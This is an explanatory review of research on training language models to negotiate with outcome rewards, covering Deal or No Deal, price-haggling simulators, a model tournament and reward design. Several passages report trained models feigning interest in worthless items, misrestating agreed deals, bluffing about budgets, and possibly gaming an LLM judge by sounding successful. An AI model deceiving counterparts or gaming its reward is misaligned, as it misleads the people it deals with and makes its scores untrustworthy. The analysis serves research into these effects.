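# Training language models to negotiate with rewards based on the deals they reach

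## Plausible messages and good deals

Training a language model to negotiate means adjusting it so that it reaches better agreements for the party it represents. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities that depend on everything written so far. It can exchange messages with a person or another program to haggle over a price or divide a set of goods. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) lists procurement, supply-chain contracting, dispute resolution and online marketplaces among the settings where such two-party bargaining takes place.

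A developer can train the model by imitation, giving it transcripts of people negotiating and adjusting it until it assigns their words a high probability. Or the developer can let the model negotiate, compute a score from the terms it gets, and make high-scoring behavior more likely. That score is an outcome reward, which depends on the result and not on how the messages read. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI research laboratory, compared the two methods on one game. Its networks were tiny by later standards, but researchers still use the game, and the 2017 results already show several difficulties of the newer work.

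### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and must agree who takes what. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and these values always add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so the two can never both score 10. They exchange free-form messages until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the split they think they agreed on. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

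One of the negotiations that Lewis and colleagues print, between a person and a model, has convenient numbers. The pool held three books, three hats and one ball. For the person a book was worth 2 points, a hat 1 and the ball 1. For the model a book was worth 1, a hat 2 and the ball 1. Some of the possible endings:

| Person takes | Model takes | Person's points | Model's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
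| 2 books, 1 hat | 1 book, 2 hats, the ball | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 books | 3 hats, the ball | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 hats, the ball | 3 books | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 books, 3 hats | the ball | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No agreement | No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows each side's outside option, which is what it gets by walking away, here zero points. A party's reservation value is the least it can accept without being worse off than if it walked away, so any split that gives it even one point is better than no deal. The surplus is how much more the two sides get in total from a deal than from walking away, which here equals the total in the last column. In the second row, the model gets 7 of the 13 points, so its surplus share is 54%.

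The first row wastes 2 points, though it looks like a sensible compromise in which each side gets some of everything. If the person swaps the hat for the model's book, each side gives up 1 point and gains 2. The result is the second row, the deal the two actually struck. Negotiators call this logrolling, which the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes as trading across issues, so that each side gains more of what it wants by giving away something it cares about less. Economists call a deal Pareto optimal when no other deal would improve one side's result without lowering the other's. This is a weak standard, since even a deal that gave the person all seven items would meet it. The nine-to-one split in the fourth row does not, because the person could have given the model a hat instead of the ball, which would have kept the person at 9 points and raised the model to 2.

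Haggling over the price of a single item is simpler than negotiating over books and hats, because the agreed price affects only how the two parties share the surplus, not how large it is. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 and a seller will accept no less than $60. These limits, which are normally private, are their reservation prices. The surplus is $40 at any price between them, and a price of $90 gives the seller three quarters of it. Bergemann and colleagues call the range from $60 to $100 the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, there is no such zone and both should walk away.

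To find a good swap, a negotiator needs to know the other side's priorities, which in this game it can learn only from the conversation. A message asking for the hats also gives evidence of what the sender values, so a negotiator can gain by sending misleading requests.

### What a person would probably say

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid $0.15 per dialogue, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. The dialogues covered 2,236 scenarios, and the researchers held back 252 of them for testing. Each dialogue became two training examples, one from each player's side.

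The imitation model was a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads and writes text one token at a time while carrying forward a running summary. It received six numbers, the count and the value of each item type, and learned to predict every token of the conversation and then the final split. Training minimised

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{0..t-1}, g) \;-\; \alpha \sum_j \log p_\theta(o_j \mid x_{0..T}, g)$$

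Here *g* is the six numbers, *x* is the tokens of the dialogue, *o* is the parts of the agreed split, and α, which the researchers set to 0.5, weights the second term. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to what the people wrote and chose. Facebook's plain-language account, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, describes the model as guessing what a human would say at each point.

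That formula does not include the points earned. It includes the values through *g*, so the network can learn that people who value hats highly ask for them. But a dialogue in which a worker settled for 3 points counts as much as one in which a worker took all 10.

In the negotiation above, the person opened by asking for the books and the hats. A reply of "Ok, deal" would have been fluent, friendly and typical of the transcripts, but it would have earned the model only 1 point out of 10. The model held out and got 7. Choosing the most likely message also favours acceptance because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, there are fewer ways to agree than to make another offer. Suppose that at a given point in a negotiation, 40% of people would write "deal" and the other 60% would make a counter-offer, spread evenly over thirty different offers and wordings. Each counter-offer then has a probability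 of 2%, so "deal" is the most probable message even though most people would have made a counter-offer.

The imitation model compromised too readily. In the deals it closed with people, it averaged 6.2 points and they averaged 7.6. Far larger models have a similar problem. Bergemann and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between negotiation and pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, which they say rewards fluency and agreeableness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, find that existing models in the buyer's role often prioritize reaching agreement over the surplus.

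### What the agreed split paid

Reinforcement learning trains the model to get results that score well, rather than to write what people would write. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing its next message based on what it has seen so far. The reward is the number it receives at the end, in this case its points from the split, or zero. A program can compute that number from the recorded choices without a human or model as judge, so researchers now call it a verifiable reward.

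Lewis and colleagues started from the imitation model and had it negotiate against a second copy of itself, whose parameters they froze. They call this self-play, although only one of the two players was learning. After each complete practice negotiation (most later papers call this a rollout) the learning copy received its score *r*. The update then assigned to each token that this copy had written a credit of

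$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

where μ is the running average of past scores, *T* the length of the dialogue and γ a discount of 0.95 that gives later tokens more of the credit. If the average so far is 5 and a negotiation pays 8, the last token gets a credit of 3 and a token twenty places earlier gets about 1.1. The update raises the probability of every token with positive credit and lowers it where the credit is negative. Subtracting the average matters because no negotiation can score below zero: without it, even a 1-point deal would push up the words that led to it. The method, known as REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

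This method is imprecise because a foolish message in a negotiation that ended well gets positive credit along with the rest. These errors average out only over many negotiations, and Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one ordinary imitation update to keep the model's language from drifting.

They also tried using the score without changing the model's parameters. Before each turn, the program drafts ten candidate messages. It simulates five complete continuations of the conversation for each candidate, writing both sides' words, since the imitation model learned to predict both speakers. It scores the split at the end of each continuation, lowers the score where the two sides might enter different splits, and sends the candidate with the highest average. The 2017 paper calls these simulated continuations "dialogue rollouts", but they are different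 from the rollouts used in training, which are practice negotiations.

### Against a model and against people

The researchers tested four systems on the held-back scenarios, first against the imitation model and then against people on Mechanical Turk. They told the people that their partners were human, and few seemed to realize that this was false. Each pair of scores below gives the system's points first and its counterpart's second. Failed negotiations count as zero unless marked otherwise.

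| System | Against the imitation model | Against people | Agreement with people | Against people, agreed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 / 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 / 7.5 |
| Planning | 7.3 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 / 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 / 7.1 |

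Reinforcement learning alone raised the score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1, and adding planning raised it to 8.3.

The results with people are much less flattering. Lewis and colleagues write that their reinforcement-trained agents outperformed the supervised ones in negotiations with humans. Counting only agreed deals, they did, by 0.2 points when trained without planning. But people walked away from that model more often, and with those failures included it averaged 4.3 points, against 4.7 for the supervised model. The system that combined reinforcement learning with planning outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, but it still earned slightly less than the supervised model. Its main effect was to lower its partners' average to 4.2, from the 5.8 they earned against the supervised model. Of the deals it reached with people, 82.4% were Pareto optimal, compared with 66.2%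 for the supervised model. Its losses came from the 43% of negotiations that ended without a deal. The supervised model with planning earned the most for its own side, at 5.2, which is still less than the 6.0 that people averaged with one another.

Differences of a few tenths are weak evidence, and a follow-up found a difference in the opposite direction. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, ran 1,415 new dialogues on Mechanical Turk. In these, a well-tuned version of the same word-by-word network scored 5.30 with people after imitation alone and 6.01 after reinforcement learning. Their table doesn't include agreement rates, so it is hard to tell whether the model had stopped causing people to walk away without a deal or had only improved the deals it closed.

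Lewis and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the walk-outs. The trained models were prone to rephrasing the same demand, which scored well in training because the frozen imitation model tended to give in. People often preferred zero points to giving in, and the models had never trained against a partner that would make that choice.

An outcome reward can also increase agreement. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the same game with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and gave it no example negotiations. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers then trained it to reproduce the dialogues that had scored above average. Its score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and its agreement rate with them rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Among the games with people that ended in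 a deal, scores did not improve over the rounds. GPT-3.5 had begun by confusing the rules and inventing items, so it gained far more from learning to finish a game than from learning to bargain. The 2017 network already knew how to finish games, so it learned to make harder demands, which offered the largest gains in its score against the frozen partner.

### Feints and garbled English

The finding that drew the most comment in 2017 was that the model feigned interest in items it didn't value. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the model and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats had any value to the model, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, and the person refused. It then asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted, leaving the model with 10 points and the person with 6. The model lost nothing by dropping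 its demand for the books, but doing so looked like a concession.

The researchers did not program this behavior, and say that their agents "learnt to deceive" simply by trying to achieve their goals. They report numerous cases but don't give a count or compare the frequency with that among people in the training data, whom they describe as generally honest. The printed example is also milder than it sounds, since giving the model the hats and the person everything else produces the largest total available, 16 points. The feint may have protected the second hat, because if the person had held out for one of the two, the score would have been 5 to 8.

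The example does show that an outcome reward gives a false claim that helps to win the hats the same credit as a true one, because the final score has no term for honesty. Imitation gives such a claim a low probability because people rarely wrote one. Yarats and Lewis describe a cruder trick, in which a model appears to accept a deal while restating it in its own favour; they found it only in models that planned ahead. Outcome rewards do not necessarily lead to deception, however. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the messages in their games and found that the share that were false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%, although their measure combines lies about values with impossible offers and confused messages.

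The reward also doesn't depend on whether the messages are in English. It is calculated only from the final split, so two models that learn together can use any string of tokens, as long as both enter matching splits at the end. Lewis and colleagues report that updating both agents led to divergence from human language, so they froze one of them. In the summer of 2017, a garbled exchange from the project, with lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", set off headlines saying that machines had invented a secret language and that the company had shut them down in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected the story, explaining that nobody had shut down an AI and that the researchers had fixed a software bug so that the programs would write in a more human-like way.

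The models that Lewis and colleagues tested with people drifted only slightly from human language. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts human text. Reinforcement learning raised it from 5.47 to 5.86, though the researchers note that some of the increase may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English. In the follow-up by Yarats and Lewis, people rated the language of the word-by-word network 3.56 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 3.52 after it. Repetition remained a problem, however, and a reinforcement-trained model based on the 2017 method sent the same message more than once in 12% of its dialogues. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) treats ungrammatical and repetitive messages as a common result of optimising the goal directly, and proposes separating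 the choice of move from its wording.

### A counterpart that reacts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since become a standard way to train models on mathematics and computer code. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, contrast negotiation with using a calculator, which returns the same answer whatever the model's policy. The validity of a proof is similarly fixed. In a negotiation, the reward depends on a counterpart that weighs offers by its own payoff and can refuse them.

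A negotiating counterpart can react within a conversation, and it can also change how it reacts from one conversation to the next. A frozen model does only the first. Its next message depends on the last one it received, but it follows the same rule in every conversation, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit that rule. A counterpart that is itself learning, or a person who has met the same tactic before, also changes the rule, so a tactic that once worked may fail even if the model using it hasn't changed.

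Bergemann and colleagues list three complications that training on mathematics lacks. The conversation grows with every round and can exceed the amount of text a model can handle during training. The opponent is part of the environment, and its behavior can change. The reward has to cover both following the rules of the exchange and getting good terms, because a model can write well-formed offers and still accept a ruinous price.

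The same policy therefore scores differently against each counterpart. The reinforcement-trained model of 2017 scored 7.1 points against the partner it practised on and 4.3 against people. Nine years later, Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of gap on the same game with much larger networks. A model with 9 billion parameters reached agreement in 89.7% of test scenarios with the fixed counterpart used in its training. With two models not used in its training, the rate was 79.4% for GLM-5.2 and 59.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

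## Negotiation environments used for training

The counterpart is one part of the environment, a program that sets up each negotiation, carries messages between the two sides, records their offers and computes the score. During training, the environment has to do this thousands of times with nobody checking the results. Bergemann and colleagues built an environment for haggling over a single item and used it for both a tournament between existing models and their own training experiments.

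### From a product listing to a score

The scenario generator starts from 2,332 product listings, 1,402 from the classified-ads site Craigslist and 930 from Amazon. Each has a description, a high past price and a low one. For a Dyson hair dryer, these prices are $429.99 and $365.49. The generator draws a reservation price for each side at random. The seller's is between 60% and 90% of the low price ($219 to $329 for the hair dryer), and the buyer's is between 40% of the low price and slightly above the high one ($146 to $436). In about 35% of scenarios, the seller's reservation price is above the buyer's, so no price suits both.

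Each model sees its own limit but not the other's. Both can see the past prices, which helps the seller. The seller's limit is never more than 90% of the low price, so it would profit at any past price it quotes. A buyer that takes those prices as the fair range will tend to overpay.

Bergemann and colleagues print a sample negotiation over a used laptop, in which the buyer will pay up to $1,200 and the seller will accept $900 or more. The seller opens at $1,400. The buyer's turn then runs as follows:

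1. The simulator turns the seller's offer into a line of text and adds it to what the buyer's model has already seen.
2. The model writes a passage of private reasoning, which the seller never sees, and then a short block of code that can call up to three tools.
3. In this case it calls one tool to send a message complaining that the price is too high for a used laptop, and another to make a formal offer of $950.
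4. The simulator runs the code, records $950 as the pending offer and passes the message and the offer to the seller.
5. The simulator checks whether the negotiation is over, which happens when someone accepts an offer, someone quits or the two sides have used up their ten rounds. Otherwise the seller moves next.

The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts. Scoring the deal takes only subtraction. The price is $150 above the seller's minimum and $150 below the buyer's maximum, so each side gets half of the $300 surplus.

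An environment also needs rules for moves that make no sense and for technical faults. The simulator lets a model accept a price beyond its own limit but records the deal as a violation, so the researchers can measure how often this happens. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Microsoft Research that rejects a reply if the conversation has moved on while the model was writing it. If a model takes too long, the system enters a default action that does nothing, so that one dropped connection doesn't waste the whole negotiation.

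Negotiations have a turn limit partly because computer memory is limited. In the simulator, the instructions take up some 2,500 tokens and each round adds about 1,100, so ten full rounds need about 13,500 tokens. This is slightly more than the 13,312 that Bergemann and colleagues allowed in training. When a negotiation grew past that length, the environment made the model quit with a reward of zero. This happened in about 3.2% of negotiations at the start of training, and less often later, as the model learned to finish sooner. A limit can also affect tactics, since a party that knows which round is the last can save a final demand for it. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, cap their negotiations over multi-issue contracts at 12 rounds but don't tell either side.

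### A price in a message may not be an offer

A program that has to work out from the text what a buyer and seller agreed will sometimes get it wrong. The buyer might write "I'll give you $1,050", which is an offer, "would you take $1,050 if I paid today?", which is a hypothetical question, or "these usually sell for about $1,050", which is a remark about the market. During training, a misreading makes the reward wrong, and the update then strengthens or weakens behavior based on a deal that never happened.

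In this simulator, a message never changes the state of the negotiation, whatever numbers it contains. In a second sample negotiation over the laptop, the seller needs at least $1,100 and the buyer can pay at most $850. The seller asks for $1,300 and the buyer offers $800. The seller then says in a message that it can't go below $1,100, the buyer replies that it can't go above $850, and the buyer quits. Four prices appear in the record, but only $1,300 and $800 are offers, because only those went through the offer tool.

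Some negotiation environments rely on people or another model to interpret the conversation. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) does this with negotiations from SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social situations. The two sides exchange free text, then a separate language model reads the transcript and rates from 0 to 10 how well one side achieved its goal. This works even for goals that don't involve a price. But the judge model reads the same persuasive messages as the counterpart, so the model being trained might raise its score by sounding successful.

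Environments without a judge separate what the parties say from what they commit to. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds Deal or No Deal so that one party writes out a complete split, listing what each side gets, and the deal closes only if the other explicitly accepts it. A program rejects malformed or one-sided deals. Tabacof and Joglekar have each party write a few sentences followed by a machine-readable action, which updates a running list of the contract's terms. The other side sees the sentences and the list.

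Binding offers make the score exact, but only for the terms it counts. The offer tool in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator has an optional field for extras, and the instructions encourage models to explore bonuses and bundles, but the score depends only on the price. A seller can therefore promise free accessories without lowering its score, while a buyer that pays $20 more to get them is scored as having lost $20.

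### Five models, 15,000 negotiations

For the tournament, Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 each play buyer and seller against every model, including itself. This gave 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 scenarios, 400 in which a deal was possible and 200 in which it wasn't. The results below are averages over all opponents in the scenarios where a deal was possible. The surplus shares cover completed deals only. The last column gives the fraction of the distance between a model's latest offer and its limit that the model gave up per round.

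| Model | Surplus share as buyer / seller | Deal rate as buyer / seller | First price asked as seller, relative to its limit | Room given up per round as buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% / 77.0% | 98.0% / 95.6% | 3.04 times | 47% / 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 72.6% | 96.7% / 91.7% | 2.06 times | 51% / 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% / 57.7% | 94.0% / 95.2% | 2.07 times | 53% / 52% |
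| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% / 49.6% | 94.4% / 92.1% | 1.97 times | 52% / 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% / 57.6% | 86.4% / 94.9% | 2.14 times | 67% / 54% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals as both buyer and seller, even though harder bargaining might be expected to drive counterparts away. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller. With a limit of $100, o3 would open at $304 and still be asking $192 after conceding 55% of the gap between its opening price and its limit. GPT-4.1 would open at $207 and drop to $151. So o3 could make a large, visible concession and still be asking roughly what the other models asked at the start.

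Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer because it conceded too quickly. Its first counter-offer cut the seller's price by 37%, more than GPT-4.1's (36%) or DeepSeek-V3's (34%) and close to o3's (39%), although the researchers describe it as cautious and unaggressive. After that, it gave up two thirds of its remaining room to concede in each round. It ended with the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals. It may have made fewer deals because a buyer that concedes this quickly soon reaches its limit and has nothing left to offer while the seller is still asking for more.

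The tournament is weaker evidence for a general rule than it looks in the table. Only one model opened very high, and only one conceded very fast, so other differences between the models could explain the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fits the ordinary expectation better than o3 does. Of all the sellers, it conceded the least and had the lowest deal rate, and it took 72.6% of the surplus. All five models were also given the same expert advice, to open aggressively and make gradually smaller concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model carried out a strategy that people had chosen.

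Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller naming the first price. The past prices, which were all above the seller's limit, probably helped sellers too, though the experiment can't separate the two effects. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the role. The buyer's average share of the surplus ranged from 11.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash buying from o3, to 61.8%, for o3 buying from DeepSeek-V3.

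In the 200 scenarios without a workable price, the right result is no deal, and the models nearly always reached it. When they failed, the seller usually accepted a loss. Across all pairings, sellers made 55 loss-making sales in these scenarios, and 50 of them were to o3, including all 23 of GPT-4.1's and all 19 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. As a seller, o3 made none. The researchers interpret the losses as a systematic difficulty with the seller's role, but their results suggest that the problem was mostly specific to having o3 as the buyer.

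### Ten environments compared

Researchers who train negotiators mostly reuse the same few games and datasets. In CraigslistBargain, from the 2018 paper *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from a real advertisement. In CaSiNo, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. AmazonHistoryPrice lists Amazon products with their price histories, and NegotiationArena has small games in which models split money, trade resources or agree on a price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgoraBench, which covers nine kinds of market, including a monopoly and one where the buyer can pay in installments. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) lets models talk before they play rock-paper-scissors, set prices as competing firms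 or bargain. In Trust-and-Split, two sides divide coins and do better if they tell each other honestly what the coins are worth to them.

| Environment | Issues | Joint gains from trading issues or items | Private information | How the sides make offers | Score | Trained in, or only tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 3 types of item | Yes | Value of each item | Free text, then a split | Points for the items received | Trained |
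| CraigslistBargain | Price | No | Buyer's target price | Free text and a price offer | Final price relative to the asking or target price | Trained |
| CaSiNo | 3 types of supplies | Yes, if priorities differ | Order of priorities | Free text, then a split | Points, up to 36 | Trained |
| AmazonHistoryPrice | Price | No | Buyer's budget, seller's cost | Talk and a separate action | Profit relative to the gap between budget and cost | Tested; Bergemann and colleagues train on similar listings |
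| NegotiationArena | Varies by game | Yes, when trading resources | Varies by game | Messages with marked offers | Money or resources at the end | Mostly tested; Jiang and colleagues train on a version of its money-splitting game |
| AgoraBench | Price, with payment terms in some markets | In some markets | Buyer's limit; often product quality | Talk and a separate action | Utility, bargaining power and what the buyer acquires | Both; Oh and colleagues fine-tune on data about human preferences |
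| Bergemann simulator | Price | No | Both limits | Messages and a separate offer tool | Share of the surplus | Both |
| Multi-issue contracts | 7 to 10 terms | Yes | Weight of each term | Sentences and a structured action | Own utility, with a penalty for no deal | Trained |
| Trust-and-Split | Coins | Yes | Value of a coin to each side | Messages, then a number | Value of the coins received | Trained |
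| GameTalk's games | Varies by game | Not in rock-paper-scissors | Varies by game | Free text, then a marked move | The game's own payoff | Trained |

Four of the ten environments are wholly or mainly about one price, so training only on these is unlikely to teach a model logrolling. CaSiNo leaves a little room for it. Two campers divide three packages of each supply, and each package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a camper, depending on how highly the camper ranks that supply. If the campers have the same priorities, their scores add up to 36 however they divide the packages. If their first and last priorities are reversed, the best division gives them 42 points between them and the worst gives them 30. In Deal or No Deal, an item can be worth nothing to one side, so a good swap can make a larger difference. Hua and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues also both train on a job interview in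 which a worker and a recruiter settle five terms, such as salary, holiday and workplace, with about 10,000 possible agreements.

Researchers score "Craigslist" negotiations differently, so results from different papers can't be compared directly. A Craigslist advertisement gives an asking price but no reservation price for the seller, so researchers have to supply whatever else the score needs. Hua and colleagues measure where the final price falls between the buyer's target and the asking price. Jiang and colleagues train only the seller, and divide the sale price by the asking price. Bergemann and colleagues draw limits for both sides at random, as described above. If an item is advertised at $100 and the buyer's target is $70, a sale at $70 scores the seller 0 out of 1 by Hua and colleagues' measure and 0.7 by Jiang and colleagues' measure.

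The scenarios also differ in whether a deal is always possible. Hua and colleagues use a marketplace game that guarantees a price acceptable to both sides, so a model trained on it never encounters a case where it should walk away. In the simulator, no deal is possible in 35% of cases, so a model could learn to walk away.

### Repetition, trust and real money

In most of these environments the two sides meet only once, so a seller's reward does not reflect the future business it could lose by misleading a buyer. Jiang and colleagues come closer to the conditions of a working business. They deploy a model, collect 400 conversations, retrain it and repeat the cycle four times, but its counterpart is a fixed model with no memory of earlier conversations. Trust-and-Split, however, runs over several rounds with the same partner, and Conchello Vendrell and colleagues allow games with several iterations.

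A negotiator can build a reputation only if new counterparts can find out how it treated earlier ones, so repeated negotiation alone is not enough. The training environments of Bergemann and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, and Tabacof and Joglekar include no record of past behaviour that new counterparts can see. An online marketplace with seller ratings would provide one, and a tactic that earns points in a single negotiation might lose money there.

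Most environments enforce deals perfectly. Once a party accepts an offer, the program awards the points, and nobody can deliver late, send a broken item or refuse to pay. AgoraBench relaxes this slightly by letting either side misrepresent facts such as product quality in all but its simplest market, which tests whether a model can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones.

Nearly all the training involves two parties. The software of Hua and colleagues can handle any number of participants, and they mention the group games Werewolf and Avalon, but the six games they train on have two sides each. Jiang and colleagues take the issues for one of their games from earlier research on groups of stakeholders, but reduce the players to two. Liu and colleagues call their training task bilateral, although Tabacof and Joglekar describe it as a multi-buyer market. The clearest exception is an older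 system, Meta's Cicero (2022), which played the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate every turn in Diplomacy and are free to break their promises. But Conchello Vendrell and colleagues point out that Cicero combined a language model with modules built specially for the game, so it is not an example of a language model learning to negotiate from outcomes alone.

Real stakes are rarest in training. The workers who played Deal or No Deal in 2017 had only a few cents at stake, and in most later environments both sides are models playing for points. Bergemann and colleagues cite two projects that came closer to real commerce. One, from 2022, trained neural networks on records of eBay negotiations, and the resulting agents opened more aggressively than human buyers, bargained for longer and did better. The other developed FishBargain, a bargaining agent tested with real sellers on Xianyu,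 a Chinese second-hand marketplace, but the agent relies on prompts and separate modules and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. Jiang and colleagues explain how a company could train a model on its own customer conversations and use purchases as the reward, but in their experiments a 7-billion-parameter model plays the customer.

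## Rewarding the agent's share of the gains

The simplest outcome reward for haggling over one item is the share of the surplus that the model wins. Liu and colleagues used it in April 2026 to train a buyer, starting from a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. A copy of the same model without this training played the seller. The researchers trained the buyer on 802 products from AmazonHistoryPrice and kept another 128 for testing. The buyer was given its budget but not the seller's cost, and it could send at most six messages.

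### What a price is worth

For a buyer with budget *B* that pays price *P* for a product that cost the seller *C*, the reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

The researchers clip the result to the range from -1 to 1. A negotiation without a deal scores 0, and one in which the buyer offers more than its budget scores -1.

Suppose the budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30. A price of $36 saves the buyer $14 of the $20 between budget and cost, so the reward is 0.7. A price of $30 would earn 1, and a price of $50 would earn 0, the same as walking away. Dividing by the gap between budget and cost puts cheap and expensive products on the same scale. Without that step, a mediocre deal on a laptop would count for more than an excellent deal on a bottle of shampoo.

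The scale can't rank deals when the budget is below the cost and the seller refuses to take a loss. Suppose the budget is $30 and the cost is $50. The seller needs at least $50, and at that price the formula gives (30 - 50) / 20, or -1. It gives -1.5 at $60 and -3 at $90, but clipping raises both to -1, so every deal the seller would accept scores -1. The buyer can still learn to walk away, because that scores 0, but the reward doesn't distinguish overspending by $20 from overspending by $60. Other researchers score failed negotiations differently, and some penalize the model for them.

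The flat penalty makes one training result easy to interpret. When no deal could suit both sides, the buyer's average reward started at -0.438. Each of these negotiations scores either 0 or -1, so the buyer must at first have overspent, or offered to, in about 44% of them. The average then rose towards zero as the buyer learned to quit. Where a deal was possible, the average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826.

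### Low openings, deadlock and recovery

If the buyer stays within its budget, its average reward is its deal rate multiplied by its average share of the surplus in the deals it closes. With the $50 budget and $30 cost, a buyer that pays $36 in nine negotiations out of ten and reaches no deal in the tenth averages 0.63. Holding out for $33 would earn 0.85 per deal, so it raises the average reward as long as the buyer closes more than 74% of its negotiations. A buyer trained on this reward should keep pressing for lower prices until doing so loses enough deals to reduce its average reward.

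That is roughly what happened. Each of the 60 training iterations covered 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products, and the GRPO algorithm then made the higher-scoring attempts at each product more likely. Liu and colleagues divide the run into four phases:

1. Until about iteration 12, the buyer's first offers fell sharply as a fraction of its budget.
2. Between iterations 12 and 20, its openings were so low that the seller kept refusing. Negotiations dragged on and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The average reward levelled off, because a few very cheap deals made up for many zeros.
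3. Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer opened slightly higher, and the deal rate recovered.
4. From iteration 30 to the end, its openings fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%.

One of the test products shows how much training changed the buyer's behavior. A bottle of cologne had a list price of $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model first offered $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0. The trained model first offered $10, then $25 and then $30, which the seller accepted. Its reward was 0.79.

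The seller could never have accepted $10 without a loss, so the offer could only help by influencing later ones. Negotiators use the term "anchor" for an opening offer that pulls the rest of the bargaining towards it. The reward did not directly favor a low first offer, since it depends on the final price and the budget limit. The buyer's instructions told it to aim for the lowest price it could get, but the untrained model had the same instructions and opened close to its limit.

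In a bargaining experiment between entrepreneurs and investors, *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) finds that anchoring with a more aggressive opening offer makes disagreement more likely but leads to better terms when the sides agree. The buyer faced the same trade-off in its deadlock phase.

Language models are also susceptible to anchors without training in negotiation. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had models play 100 bargaining games against themselves, with the seller always naming the first price. The correlation between the first price and the final one was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers tended to open at a few round figures, often 50, whatever the item had cost them. This makes it less likely that the correlation arose because high openings signalled high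 costs.

Some models resist anchors better than others. In the simulated price negotiations of *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), sellers that used anchoring got higher prices from GPT-4o buyers. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, led to a lower price in 35 of 50 closely examined cases. A buyer that has learned to open at $10 may therefore depend on the seller being susceptible to anchoring.

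### Persuasion or better offers

Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to persuasion. They say the buyer's low opening offers failed in iterations 12 to 20 because it lacked the language to support them, and succeeded after iteration 30 because it had become better at talking the seller down. Their evidence is the training curves and the two cologne transcripts.

The transcripts are ambiguous about whether the trained buyer learned to persuade. It made a final offer of $30 and wrote "I can go no higher. That's my best offer", although it could have paid another $26. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, so the bluff may have helped. But the seller also noted that $30 was comfortably above cost, and it had already said, in reply to the buyer's $10 opening offer, that it couldn't go below $30. The clearest change in the buyer's language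 is that it stopped revealing its real budget, which is useful but isn't persuasion.

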